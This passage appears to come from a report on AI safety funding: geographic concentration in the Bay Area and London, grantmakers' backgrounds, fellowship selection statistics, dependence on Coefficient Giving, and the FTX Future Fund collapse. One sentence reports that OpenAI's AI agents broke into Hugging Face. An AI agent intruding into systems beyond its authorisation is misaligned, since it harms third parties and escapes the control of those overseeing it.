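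Regrantors also move very little money. Their $2 million is about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, so we can learn almost nothing about the largest funder from the count. A much better count might start from Manifund's *Trace*, which anyone can download and which covered more than 1,800 recipients at launch, according to *Announcing Trace*. It would require finding out where each recipient lived when the grant was made, and leaving out entries that are only estimates of a fund's total giving.

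### The 2019 count of community grants

The most detailed count of grants by location is from 2019 and covers a field related to AI safety. An anonymous member of the effective altruism movement examined three programmes that funded "community building", which included local groups, online forums and some research. The analyst disclosed having applied unsuccessfully to at least one funding programme of this kind.

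| Programme | Who ran it | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| Community Building Grants | The Centre for Effective Altruism's team in Oxford | European groups got 89.5% of the funded staff, North American groups 9.6% |
| EA Grants, first round, community projects only | Mainly the Centre's staff in the Bay Area | 56% to Bay Area projects on improving human reasoning, 27% to philosophy projects with Oxford ties |
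| Meta Fund | A committee with four of its five members in London | Mostly Oxford, Cambridge and London |

Across all three programmes, just over half of the money went to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85% went to Europe. Each programme's money tended to go to places near the people running it. The analyst saw this as ordinary human behaviour rather than bad faith, and thought the real problem was the overlap between the programmes' networks.

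The method probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because the analyst sorted grants by personal ties rather than by address. A grant that sent an Oxford graduate to Harvard, for example, counted towards Oxford. Europe's 85% share also looks less lopsided when compared with attendance than with the number of local groups. Europe had half of the movement's groups, but they attracted 72% of the new attendees and 57% of the most committed members, so a funder that cared about attendance would have sent most of its money there anyway.

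The Centre for Effective Altruism replied with its acceptance rates for Community Building Grants: 80% for applications from the UK, 60% for the rest of Europe, 50% for the Bay Area, 80% for the rest of the US, and 65–70% for everywhere else. These figures show no general preference for Europe, and the Bay Area had the lowest rate. The analyst accepted that European groups got most of the money because they sent far more applications and asked for larger amounts.

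The programme's lead said the team didn't know why so few people elsewhere had applied. The programme had announced its first round with one post on a forum and another in a Facebook group for organisers. Afterwards, a well-connected member in the Bay Area mentioned it to about three people there, and none of them had heard of it. So even living in a hub didn't help people much if the news spread through a network they weren't part of.

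EA Grants relied more obviously on personal networks. Its first round was public, drew 722 applicants and gave out about $480,000. The next was open only to people who had been referred, and it gave out about $850,000. The Centre's managing director agreed that these closed rounds had relied too heavily on the grantmakers' own contacts, who were clustered in a few places. The person in charge of the referral round lived in Fort Worth, Texas, at the time, which suggests that where evaluators live is a poor guide to where their contacts are.

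These programmes were small and most of their grants weren't for AI safety, so the percentages aren't a reliable guide to 2026. The exchange still shows that a funder can treat its applicants evenly and yet miss most of the people it would have liked to fund. This is harder to check at Coefficient Giving, because many of its grants had no pool of applicants to compare with the recipients.

### Who the grantmakers are

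The best-known study of grantmakers' backgrounds is a 2025 census by the former head of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI laws. Earlier that year, Coefficient Giving had decided not to fund the group, so the author had a personal stake in showing that funders undervalue political work. He disclosed the connection and sent drafts to the funders for correction.

He used LinkedIn and the organisations' websites to look up the staff who handle AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15% of one, he got the equivalent of five advocates. A similar calculation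 for people from academic-style research came to 19, or almost four researchers for every advocate.

The weights are arbitrary, and the borderline cases included unfilled jobs at Longview. But researchers would still outnumber advocates by about two to one if all five borderline cases were counted as full advocates, and by nearly nine to one if all five were counted as researchers. The census also found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. It left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators, and the AI teams have hired people since.

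The author's explanation of these numbers is less convincing than the numbers. He had estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy, and he argued that grantmakers with research backgrounds feel more comfortable funding people like themselves. That may be true, but the causation could easily run the other way, because a field made up mostly of researchers will produce mostly grantmakers with research backgrounds. American tax law also limits how foundations can pay for lobbying, which would hold back grants to advocates whoever was in charge. The census covers careers rather than places, so it is evidence of a shared professional background and not of a Bay Area or London circle.

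Education is another possible link. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, named four colleagues who had joined Coefficient Giving early in their careers. In September 2026 a commenter, Jenna Parr, replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, but gave no sources. Even if Parr is right, the four may not be typical of the 43 people on the AI teams, because Muehlhauser picked them to show that young recruits can do well. As Parr pointed out, the information would still be useful to applicants from other universities, because the post had encouraged recent graduates in general to apply.

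Some funders have looked for evaluators with different contacts. In 2019 a commenter assumed that at least three of the four people on the Long-Term Future Fund's grant team lived in the Bay Area. Oliver Habryka, a team member, replied that only he did. The others were spread across places such as Australia, Hong Kong and Washington. Habryka added that the fund had chosen its members partly because their networks didn't overlap. Outsiders can overestimate how close a group of evaluators is, especially when they know it mainly through one member.

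People who live in different cities can still share the same ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. They looked at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities support each other. For example, a student might find the community through a forum, take its career advice, join an AI company, and keep reading safety research on the same forum.

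Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustains itself and why its ideas spread, but they don't compare successful and unsuccessful grant applicants. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites their study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming too uniform in its thinking. If that is right, a researcher in Melbourne who has spent five years on the forums may be better known to funders than a professor in San Francisco who has never visited them. "Bay Area and London networks" would then be a partly inaccurate name for a community that exists largely online.

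### The case for hubs

Much of the concentration in the Bay Area and London would exist without any favouritism. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Anyone who wants to study the most advanced models, or to persuade the people building them to be more careful, has good reason to live nearby. The people who care most about AI safety are the most likely to move for it, so after a few years the hubs will contain an unusually large share of the strongest candidates.

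Working near each other also helps researchers move faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. Researchers in the same building can share a result the same day. New organisations benefit too. BlueDot pays for people to spend five days at an incubator in San Francisco, and its first 50 participants have since raised more than $10 million from other funders. Some would surely have raised money anyway, but meeting people there could plausibly have helped.

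References often contain information that an application can't. A new project has no results to examine, so the evaluator is mostly judging the founder. A former colleague will know whether that person finishes things, admits mistakes and can be trusted with something dangerous. This matters more in AI safety than in most charity work because a reckless project could do real harm, such as by publishing a way around a model's safeguards. Evaluators who ignored references to be fair to applicants they don't know would lose some of the best evidence available.

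In the 2019 debate, defenders of the grants also pointed to venture capital. Investors lose money if they overlook a good company, yet they too rely on contacts and put about a quarter of the world's venture capital into the Bay Area. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports less than it seems to, because the other three-quarters goes elsewhere and investors who all know the same people can share a blind spot for years. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, provides evidence for both sides. It did well partly by being easier for strangers to approach, but it also made the founders it accepted move to the Bay Area.

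The defence is weaker when people move to be near the funding. If a researcher in São Paulo can only get a grant after a year of meeting people in Berkeley, the move will later look like evidence that talented people prefer Berkeley. A funder that waits for people to arrive is also partly selecting for the ability to move. Some researchers can't move because of visas, children or sick parents, and nothing suggests that they are worse at research.

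Much safety research is also done outside the funders' usual circle. One tracker of AI safety papers recorded 954 for 2026, of which only 150 involved a dedicated safety organisation or funder on its list. MATS ranked first among institutions with 48 papers, but Mila, a university institute in Montreal, had 46, more than Google DeepMind's 42. These counts don't measure quality, and some of the other 804 papers may be only loosely connected to safety. Still, it would be surprising if hardly any of the researchers behind them were worth funding.

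Close networks can also narrow what a field works on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a neural network do) "misguided", and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Researchers in older areas of language technology complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods. Hendrycks may be wrong about the research, but an idea's popularity is weak evidence that it is right if most grantmakers and researchers heard about it from the same few people.

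The argument for hubs is therefore strongest for technical research that depends on AI companies, their staff or their computers. It is much weaker for work on national laws, where somebody who knows the civil service in Delhi or Brasília has an advantage that people can't gain by spending time in San Francisco. Astralis and a few others fund such work outside the hubs.

### Telling favouritism from migration

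Both explanations predict a concentration of grants in the Bay Area and London, so a count showing that 80% went there would not show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ for other data, most of which only the funders could collect.

| What to compare | If evaluators favour people they know | If able people have moved to the hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of proposals that reviewers scored equally without seeing names | Acquaintances win more often | Little difference |
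| Later results of the grants that only just got approved | Strangers' projects do better, because they had to clear a higher bar | Little difference |
| The same person's applications before and after moving | Success jumps although the work is no better | Success rises along with the quality of the work |

The second comparison has to use borderline grants. If a funder compared all its grants, a few brilliant acquaintances could raise their group's average and hide that the weakest ones were funded too easily. The third comparison also needs care, since people often move just as their careers are taking off.

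The Survival and Flourishing Fund may be the best placed to try this, because several of its evaluators estimate the value of the same applicant. If each evaluator also recorded how well they knew the applicant, the fund could see whether acquaintances give higher values than strangers do. A gap might reflect favouritism, or acquaintances might know more about the applicant. The fund could find out which by checking after two or three years whose estimates were more accurate.

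It is harder for Coefficient Giving to estimate how many good candidates it misses. Its staff choose many of the groups they investigate, so they have no applications from the people they overlook or from those who never heard that money was available. To make the estimate, staff would have to pick some researchers at random from outside their networks, investigate them as seriously as they would someone a friend recommended, and see how many deserved a grant.

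## Finding talent outside the existing circles

Someone with no contacts in AI safety usually starts with a free online course, tries for a mentored fellowship, perhaps lives on a small grant for a few months, and then applies for jobs. Newcomers can enter at each of these steps, and thousands do. But Coefficient Giving helps fund most of the steps, and the later ones mostly take place around San Francisco or in London.

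### From an online course to a job

A data scientist in Bogotá who has read about AI risk but knows nobody who works on it could start with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes career grants. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* describes a 30-hour course that students can take over six days or six weeks. They read and write for two or three hours at a time, then discuss the material on Zoom with about eight others and a facilitator. The courses are free, and more than 10,000 people have taken one, according to BlueDot's *About us*. In 2022 BlueDot had 400 students.

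BlueDot starts selecting promising students during its course. It introduces them to employers and fellowship organisers, and gives some of them small grants. Other students can also finish the course, but they will probably have to find their next step themselves.

Short residential camps are another way into the field. ML4Good runs them for about 20 people at a time. Its summer 2026 announcement listed two technical camps in the UK and France and two governance camps in France, with one in East Asia to follow. Participants pay for their own travel. Some help is available to people from a camp's region who need it, but the data scientist would have to buy a flight to Europe.

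The next step for a would-be researcher is often a fellowship with an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the best known, gave its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and paid for their housing, meals and travel for 12 weeks. According to MATS, about three-quarters of fellows continue on a funded extension of six to twelve months, and roughly half come from outside the US. Most of the summer 2026 group were due to work in Berkeley, but the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offered London to anyone who couldn't get a US visa.

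MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts the people who remained at each point that summer.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The biggest cut came before any mentor had looked at the applications. A language model scored each one, and for experimental research the score was 50% research skill, 35% technical ability and 15% soft skills. MATS counted research experience in full if it closely matched the mentors' subjects, but multiplied the research score by 0.6 if it came from a distant field. An applicant who scored 8 out of 10 on everything would get 8.0 overall with closely related experience, but 6.4 with experience from a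 distant field (0.5 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8). This is a reasonable way to find people who can start quickly, but it puts newcomers who have just changed subject at a disadvantage.

Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an application to an earlier MATS round, including 13 hours on questions from individual mentors, and didn't get a place. That application required two references, which are harder to get for someone who knows nobody in the field.

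MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI did worse than average, at 4.4%. People with referees from safety organisations have often already done safety research, so these differences don't show that the referee's name swayed anyone. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee from a safety organisation, so a newcomer can be ranked without one.

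MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from an earlier cohort. The 32 with a referee from a safety organisation later got slightly higher ratings from their mentors, averaging 7.65 out of 10 compared with 7.31 for the rest. Knowing about the referee did not improve predictions based on the reviewers' scores. If mentors had been favouring people they knew slightly, those fellows might have been weaker. The higher ratings are therefore mild evidence against favouritism, but the mentors were rating people they had chosen themselves.

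The data scientist can also apply for a grant without doing a fellowship or a course. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200. Its career transition grants average about $63,000. For these, BlueDot asks for recent evidence of ability and work samples, accepts comparable work from other fields, and may contact a reference (*Career Transition Grants*). Staff have also approached people and suggested they apply (*We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*). BlueDot publishes how many grants it has made but not how many people it has turned down, so applicants can't work out their odds.

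The last step, finding a job in the field, may be the hardest. In an interview BlueDot published in October 2026, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. One estimate puts the number of people finishing AI safety fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. If most of them wanted a job in the field, the field would have to nearly double in a year to employ them. Experienced researchers are scarce, so employers tend to prefer candidates who need little supervision, and few people can work that independently straight out of a 12-week programme.

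Some published success rates are hard to reconcile with these numbers. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, which is believable for such a selective programme. BlueDot has said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, about as many as the whole field employs, so either BlueDot counts many other kinds of work or the figure covers only some of its students.

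### One funder at several steps

Coefficient Giving is a large funder of both BlueDot and MATS, and it also funds many of the groups that might hire the data scientist afterwards. It tells newcomers who are still exploring their options to try BlueDot or 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving's staff influence who enters AI safety indirectly, by deciding which training organisations can grow, and those organisations decide which newcomers are promising. Because the staff don't choose BlueDot's students or MATS's fellows, they are unlikely to reject the same person repeatedly. But if the training organisations all looked for the same qualities, someone without those qualities could be rejected by all of them, and Coefficient Giving might never hear of that person.

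Some people also help select candidates at more than one organisation. Erwan has been a mentor for founders and field-builders at MATS, according to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, and MATS mentors choose their own fellows. BlueDot might therefore judge the same person as a student, a MATS fellow and a grant applicant. That helps people who impressed BlueDot early on, but probably hurts those who made a poor start.

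Independent decisions matter most to applicants who are good but unusual. Suppose three funders each have a 20% chance of backing such a person. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one funds them is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three rely on the same opinion, the chance stays at 20%.

Until May 2026, BlueDot and Coefficient Giving made career grants separately. They then reviewed Coefficient Giving's applications together for several weeks, with Coefficient Giving making the final decision. BlueDot took over the programme completely in September. Applicants now have one fewer funder to apply to, but BlueDot decides in about two weeks, whereas Coefficient Giving aimed for six.

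The transfer also changed who can get money. Until a few months ago, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* accepted applicants from any country and paid for master's degrees and PhDs. BlueDot generally doesn't fund degrees, and it can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China, Russia, Venezuela and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. India and China alone have more than a third of the world's people. BlueDot doesn't explain each restriction, but some probably follow from sanctions or local law. India, for example, tightly regulates foreign donations.

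Coefficient Giving's own examples include two people whose degrees it funded. Alexandra Souly took a BlueDot course while working as a software engineer at Microsoft. A Coefficient Giving grant then paid for a master's degree in London, and after an internship at Berkeley she joined the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, received one grant in 2020 to move into AI governance and another in 2021 for a PhD at Cambridge. BlueDot would need to make an exception to pay for either degree today. Coefficient Giving chose these cases because they went well, so they don't show how degrees compare with other uses of the money.

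The data scientist can also seek funding elsewhere. The GTR AI Safety Fund accepts proposals of one to three pages from people anywhere and aims to reply within 21 days. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund also take applications from individuals. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers career grants of up to $500,000, but people can only approach it by email. All of these funders are small next to Coefficient Giving, and Halcyon's biggest grants are clearly for people with long careers.

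### What wider searches have found

The UK AI Security Institute has run one of the broadest searches so far. Its Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed every application, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

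Coefficient Giving isn't among the project's named backers, so this was a fairly independent judgement. The winners the institute highlights come from fields that most AI safety funders rarely reach. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study rules and incentives, and a Stanford team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli is trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. But all four are professors at famous universities, and a third project belongs to LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers. The search reached well beyond the usual AI safety groups, but it didn't necessarily find anyone obscure.

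Its results were also less international than its applications. The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Whether applicants from the other 34 countries did unusually badly depends on how many of them there were. If each of the 34 countries with the fewest applicants had sent three proposals, about seven of those countries should have won something at the overall success rate of 7.5%, making roughly 15 winning countries instead of eight. If each had sent only one, we would expect two or three of them to win, and a result of eight countries would be unremarkable. The institute's announcement doesn't break down applications by country, so either is possible.

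In February 2026, UK AISI expected to open another funding round that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI plans more academic grants. Unsuccessful applicants who spent the spring improving their proposals may have nowhere to submit them.

Smaller open calls turn most people away too.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Money awarded |
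|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% | About £27 million |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $1 million |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | Over 100 | 8 | Under 8% | $132,000 |

The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Max Harms manages it for Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley group behind Lightcone Commons, and ran the first round by email. The awards averaged $16,500, so the round was a cheap way to hear from a hundred people about a narrow subject. The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. Such prizes could suit outsiders, because judges can read the work instead of guessing whether a stranger will deliver it. They are much less useful to people who can't afford to work for months without pay.

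Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $5 million on an open call for organisations that help people into socially valuable careers. It received 474 applications and sent 111 to a second stage, then expected to spend about $13 million because the applications were more numerous and better than it had anticipated. Many of the grants were for other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, so the result is weak evidence about the supply of AI safety researchers. Still, staff who work on careers full-time had underestimated how many good applications a public call would attract.

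A closer test would be the call for technical safety research that Coefficient Giving opened in February 2025, with about $40 million for 21 research areas. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or how many of the winners its staff didn't already know. Peter Favaloro remarked that staff had missed surprisingly few excellent projects, which suggests the opposite of what the careers call did. Both could be right, since good careers advisers can come from many professions, while few people can run a strong experiment on whether a model is hiding something.

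The newest search is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a public call for people to start AI safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, and funding can pass $200 million for one that is ready to expand. There is no deadline, and software filters out submissions that seem to be AI-generated or unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Astral Codex Ten advertised the call to its readers, many of whom don't work in the field.

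Tailwind is open to strangers, but Coefficient Giving may most hope to hear from staff at the leading AI companies. It singled them out in its announcement as people who could do more good by starting their own projects. They know the technology, and many already live near the funders. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published results yet showing who has applied.

Luke Muehlhauser reports that much of the team's success came from founders outside its immediate networks. This is encouraging, and it is the most direct claim by a large funder that searching more widely works. But it is hard to know how far outside those networks the founders were. A founder whom nobody at Coefficient Giving had met might be a friend of a grantee, a former Google executive or a civil servant in Brazil, and only the civil servant would do much to answer the complaint about Bay Area and London networks.

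### Africa, Latin America and Asia

People who work on AI governance in cities such as Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo argue that funders look for publications and a well-known employer. They say this leads funders to check whether they can verify a person through channels they already trust, instead of judging the person's work. Some of these people draft rules, run training and contribute to international debates without a salary.

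This complaint has some merit. In its public call on AI governance, Coefficient Giving preferred people with a track record at an established institution, and MATS's figures show how much better applicants do when they have referees in the field. But the people who make the complaint usually don't list rejected projects that others could assess. Getting a government to use a governance framework is also harder than drafting one, and a funder would be right to ask about adoption.

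Abungu's career shows how a funder can help someone get past this problem. In 2020 he had a background in constitutional law and no career in AI. Coefficient Giving paid for a year of reading and research, including six months with a group at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He now also works at the ILINA Program, which Coefficient Giving funds to train AI governance researchers in Africa, and he hopes to "help more talented Africans begin researching AI safety–related governance". So one early grant to an outsider may bring in many others, though Abungu got his credentials from the same few British institutions that funders already trusted.

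Of the 13 main funders in Manifund's bulletin, only Astralis has a stated focus on a region outside Europe and North America. It supports AI safety expertise and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. In its first 18 months it gave more than 15 organisations an average of around $2 million each, and it hopes to grant $100 million in 2027. It doesn't publish how much of its funding goes to Asia. It normally doesn't accept unsolicited requests, so a new group in Manila would usually need Astralis to find it first.

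Astralis Foundation's call for projects on "middle powers", countries other than the US and China that could still influence AI, was an exception. Anyone could apply until 23 October 2026 with a form that took under an hour, and most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis names the EU and ten countries, mainly rich ones such as France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It says the list isn't fixed, but India and all of Africa and Latin America are missing from it. Julian Hazell, one of the two people who drafted the call, used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, which shows that even a funder with a different geographic focus can draw its staff from the same small profession.

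Other efforts are modest. The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit, typically offered $30,000 to $100,000 in its latest round, which closed in October, and has added a small community site in Cape Town. But it strongly prefers grantees who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. None of the main funders seems to publish a total for Latin America or India, and the available examples are too scattered to calculate one.

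Many programmes bring people from these regions to the hubs instead. BlueDot's next in-person course runs for eight weeks in San Francisco from February 2027 and covers flights, housing and food, according to its *Programs*. This is a generous offer to someone in Nairobi who can get a visa and leave home for two months, but it does less for AI policy in Kenya if the best participants stay in California.

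### What rejection figures can show

A programme's success rate depends a lot on how easy it is to apply, so a rate of 6% doesn't mean that it turned away 94 good people for every six it accepted. BlueDot's form for a small grant takes 15 minutes, so people with only a passing interest may fill it in, whereas few of them would spend 22 hours applying to MATS.

The same people also appear in several programmes' figures. Applicants can reuse much of what they write for one programme when they apply to another, as yeedrag recommended. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, which have 50 places each. Each fellowship accepts 5% of its applications, but if nobody gets two offers, 250 people, or a quarter of the applicants, find a place. The fellowships' rejections would add up to 4,750, although only 1,000 people applied.

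We learn more from the applicants whom reviewers liked but didn't accept. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, all of whom mentors had ranked. On grantmaking.ai, at least 58 of the projects that reviewers had endorsed received no money. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost around $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Some probably found money elsewhere. The rest lacked places or money but, at least in the reviewers' opinion, not ability.

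In other cases, there aren't enough people to read the applications. MATS used its scoring system to cut the pool to a size that mentors could manage, and 1,187 people who had passed the first screen never reached a mentor. Reviewers on grantmaking.ai neither endorsed nor screened out 347 applications. Additional grantmakers might find good people in both groups, but nobody knows how many.

There is also evidence that strong applicants are scarce. The guide *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that applicants far outnumber places overall, but several fellowships have left places unfilled because the remaining applicants fell below a fixed standard. Adding places at those fellowships would achieve nothing unless they also lowered the standard or found better applicants. The shortage seems worst among experienced people who could supervise others, who are also the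 least likely to apply for a 12-week fellowship.

Selection is also so uncertain that programmes must be missing some good people. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. A timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with how well they then did.

For a rough calculation, assume that application scores and true ability both follow a bell curve, and that the scores explain a quarter of the variation in ability. If a programme with 2,203 applicants takes the 126 with the highest scores, only about 32 of the 126 most able applicants get in. If the scores explain half of the variation, about 50 do. The real figure for MATS may be higher than either, since it could only study people it had admitted, who are more alike than the whole pool, and mentors' ratings are themselves a rough measure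 of ability. The people who get in by luck are mostly good too, so the loss is smaller than these figures suggest.

The field therefore almost certainly misses talented people among those who narrowly fail to get in. It is much less certain that funders have overlooked many outstanding people in cities such as Lagos or São Paulo. Good applicants from outside AI safety did respond to the open calls, but the best-documented winners already had distinguished careers. Rejection counts also exclude people who never heard about a programme or who didn't apply because it was in Berkeley.

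Programmes could learn more by following up the people they only just rejected. If those people do as well after two years as the ones who only just got in, the programme is either choosing almost at random near the cut-off or adding little to its fellows' careers. ML4Good plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. MATS is wary of going further and picking some fellows by lottery, because its mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and because it thinks there may be only a few years left in which the research can matter. These are fair objections to a lottery, but MATS could contact the 63 people on its waiting list without changing how it selects fellows.

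Some rejected applicants eventually get in. People who had applied to MATS before did better in 2026 than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them got through the early screens. They may have improved, learned how to write the application, or been determined enough to try again. Reapplying is easier for someone with savings and a flexible job than for someone supporting a family on a salary in Nairobi.

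## What happens to grantees when one funder dominates

People who do get into the field often join a group funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. How much this matters depends on what the group could do if the money stopped. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors through the firm Ultra Philanthropy, proposes testing whether anyone else could pay for most of a group's budget if its main funder left. He thinks the answer is often no, in AI safety and in several other causes. He has a stake in this, since he sells advice to donors and runs a small fund of his own.

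### Who could take over

The test is easy for a small group to pass and hard for a large one. The table spreads two of Coefficient Giving's recent grants evenly over their terms and treats them as the whole budget. It then compares half of that budget with what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy expect to give to all their grantees in 2026.

| Group | Yearly budget | Needed to pay half | Share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving | Share of Longview's giving |
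|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented small group | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | $11.3 million | 18% | 6% |
| Redwood Research | $35 million | $17.5 million | 27% | 9% |

A single one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 40 Speculators could rescue the small group. Rescuing Redwood would take more than a quarter of the fund's money for the year, which about a hundred other groups also want. Longview could in principle rescue Redwood more easily, but much of the money it moves belongs to donors who decide for themselves where to give.

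Lewars says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. By Manifund's estimates for 2026, that is true for ten of the twelve other funders. The exceptions are Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. AI safety groups have no way to apply to the OpenAI Foundation, and its money would be awkward for some of them. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigator that depended on the OpenAI Foundation for funding would have been much less convincing.

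The funders that could replace a dominant one also tend to listen to one another. *Forethought has room for more funding* reports that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both endorsed the group and are pitching it to their donors. Having both endorsements helps a group, but if it lost one, it would have to explain why to the other funder.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024) that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from that one donor. He had helped to evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the figure was an informed impression rather than a count. It is hard to say how many groups it describes.

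Coefficient Giving's share of the field's money will probably be lower this year than in 2025. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million in total, and Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million of that (36%) in 2025. Coefficient Giving's true share of BlueDot's funding must be higher, because it also paid BlueDot to take over its career grants, but the share may well be below 80%.

Other changes have had the opposite effect. Todd expected new donors to cover the worst gaps within a couple of years and mentioned cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund. The fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money doesn't seem to have arrived and that the plan is no longer on the fund's website. Coefficient Giving has also helped to start groups, such as Resolution, and written their first large cheques. So the field as a whole probably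 depends less on one funder than it did in 2024, but some of its biggest new groups depend on that funder almost completely.

### What a single buyer can do

Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. The textbook case is a town with one large employer, which can hold wages down because workers have nowhere else to work. Lewars applies the idea to grants. Many groups offer research, training or policy work, and one funder buys most of it.

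Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for good staff. If anything, this bids prices up, so the part of monopsony theory that predicts underpayment fits badly.

A group with one realistic funder has good reason to plan work that the funder will like, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving asks it to. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which groups wondered aloud what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Outsiders can't measure how often this affects a group's plans, because projects dropped at the planning stage don't appear in grants databases.

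Dependence on one funder also makes ordinary mistakes more harmful. If one of ten similar funders misjudges a group, the group loses some time and one of its ten possible sources of money. The same misjudgement at Coefficient Giving could close the group, even if the grantmaker was only 60% sure and would have been happy for another funder to support it. One organisation is also unlikely to be good at every size of grant. Todd pointed out that Coefficient Giving could easily miss individuals, new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and anyone who needed an answer quickly.

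Having one dominant funder can also help grantees. Coefficient Giving often gives general support, which a group can spend as it sees fit, sometimes for two or three years, and it asks most grantees for no formal reports. A director with that kind of grant may have more freedom than one who has to satisfy eight funders with different forms, deadlines and favourite projects, but problems arise when the grant is due for renewal.

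### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to be getting a second big funder. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the FTX Future Fund, which announced in February that it hoped to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million. The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

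Most groups still waiting for a payment didn't get it. Even groups that had already been paid could face a demand to return the money, because the people who wind up a bankrupt company can try to recover what it gave away and use it to repay customers and other creditors.

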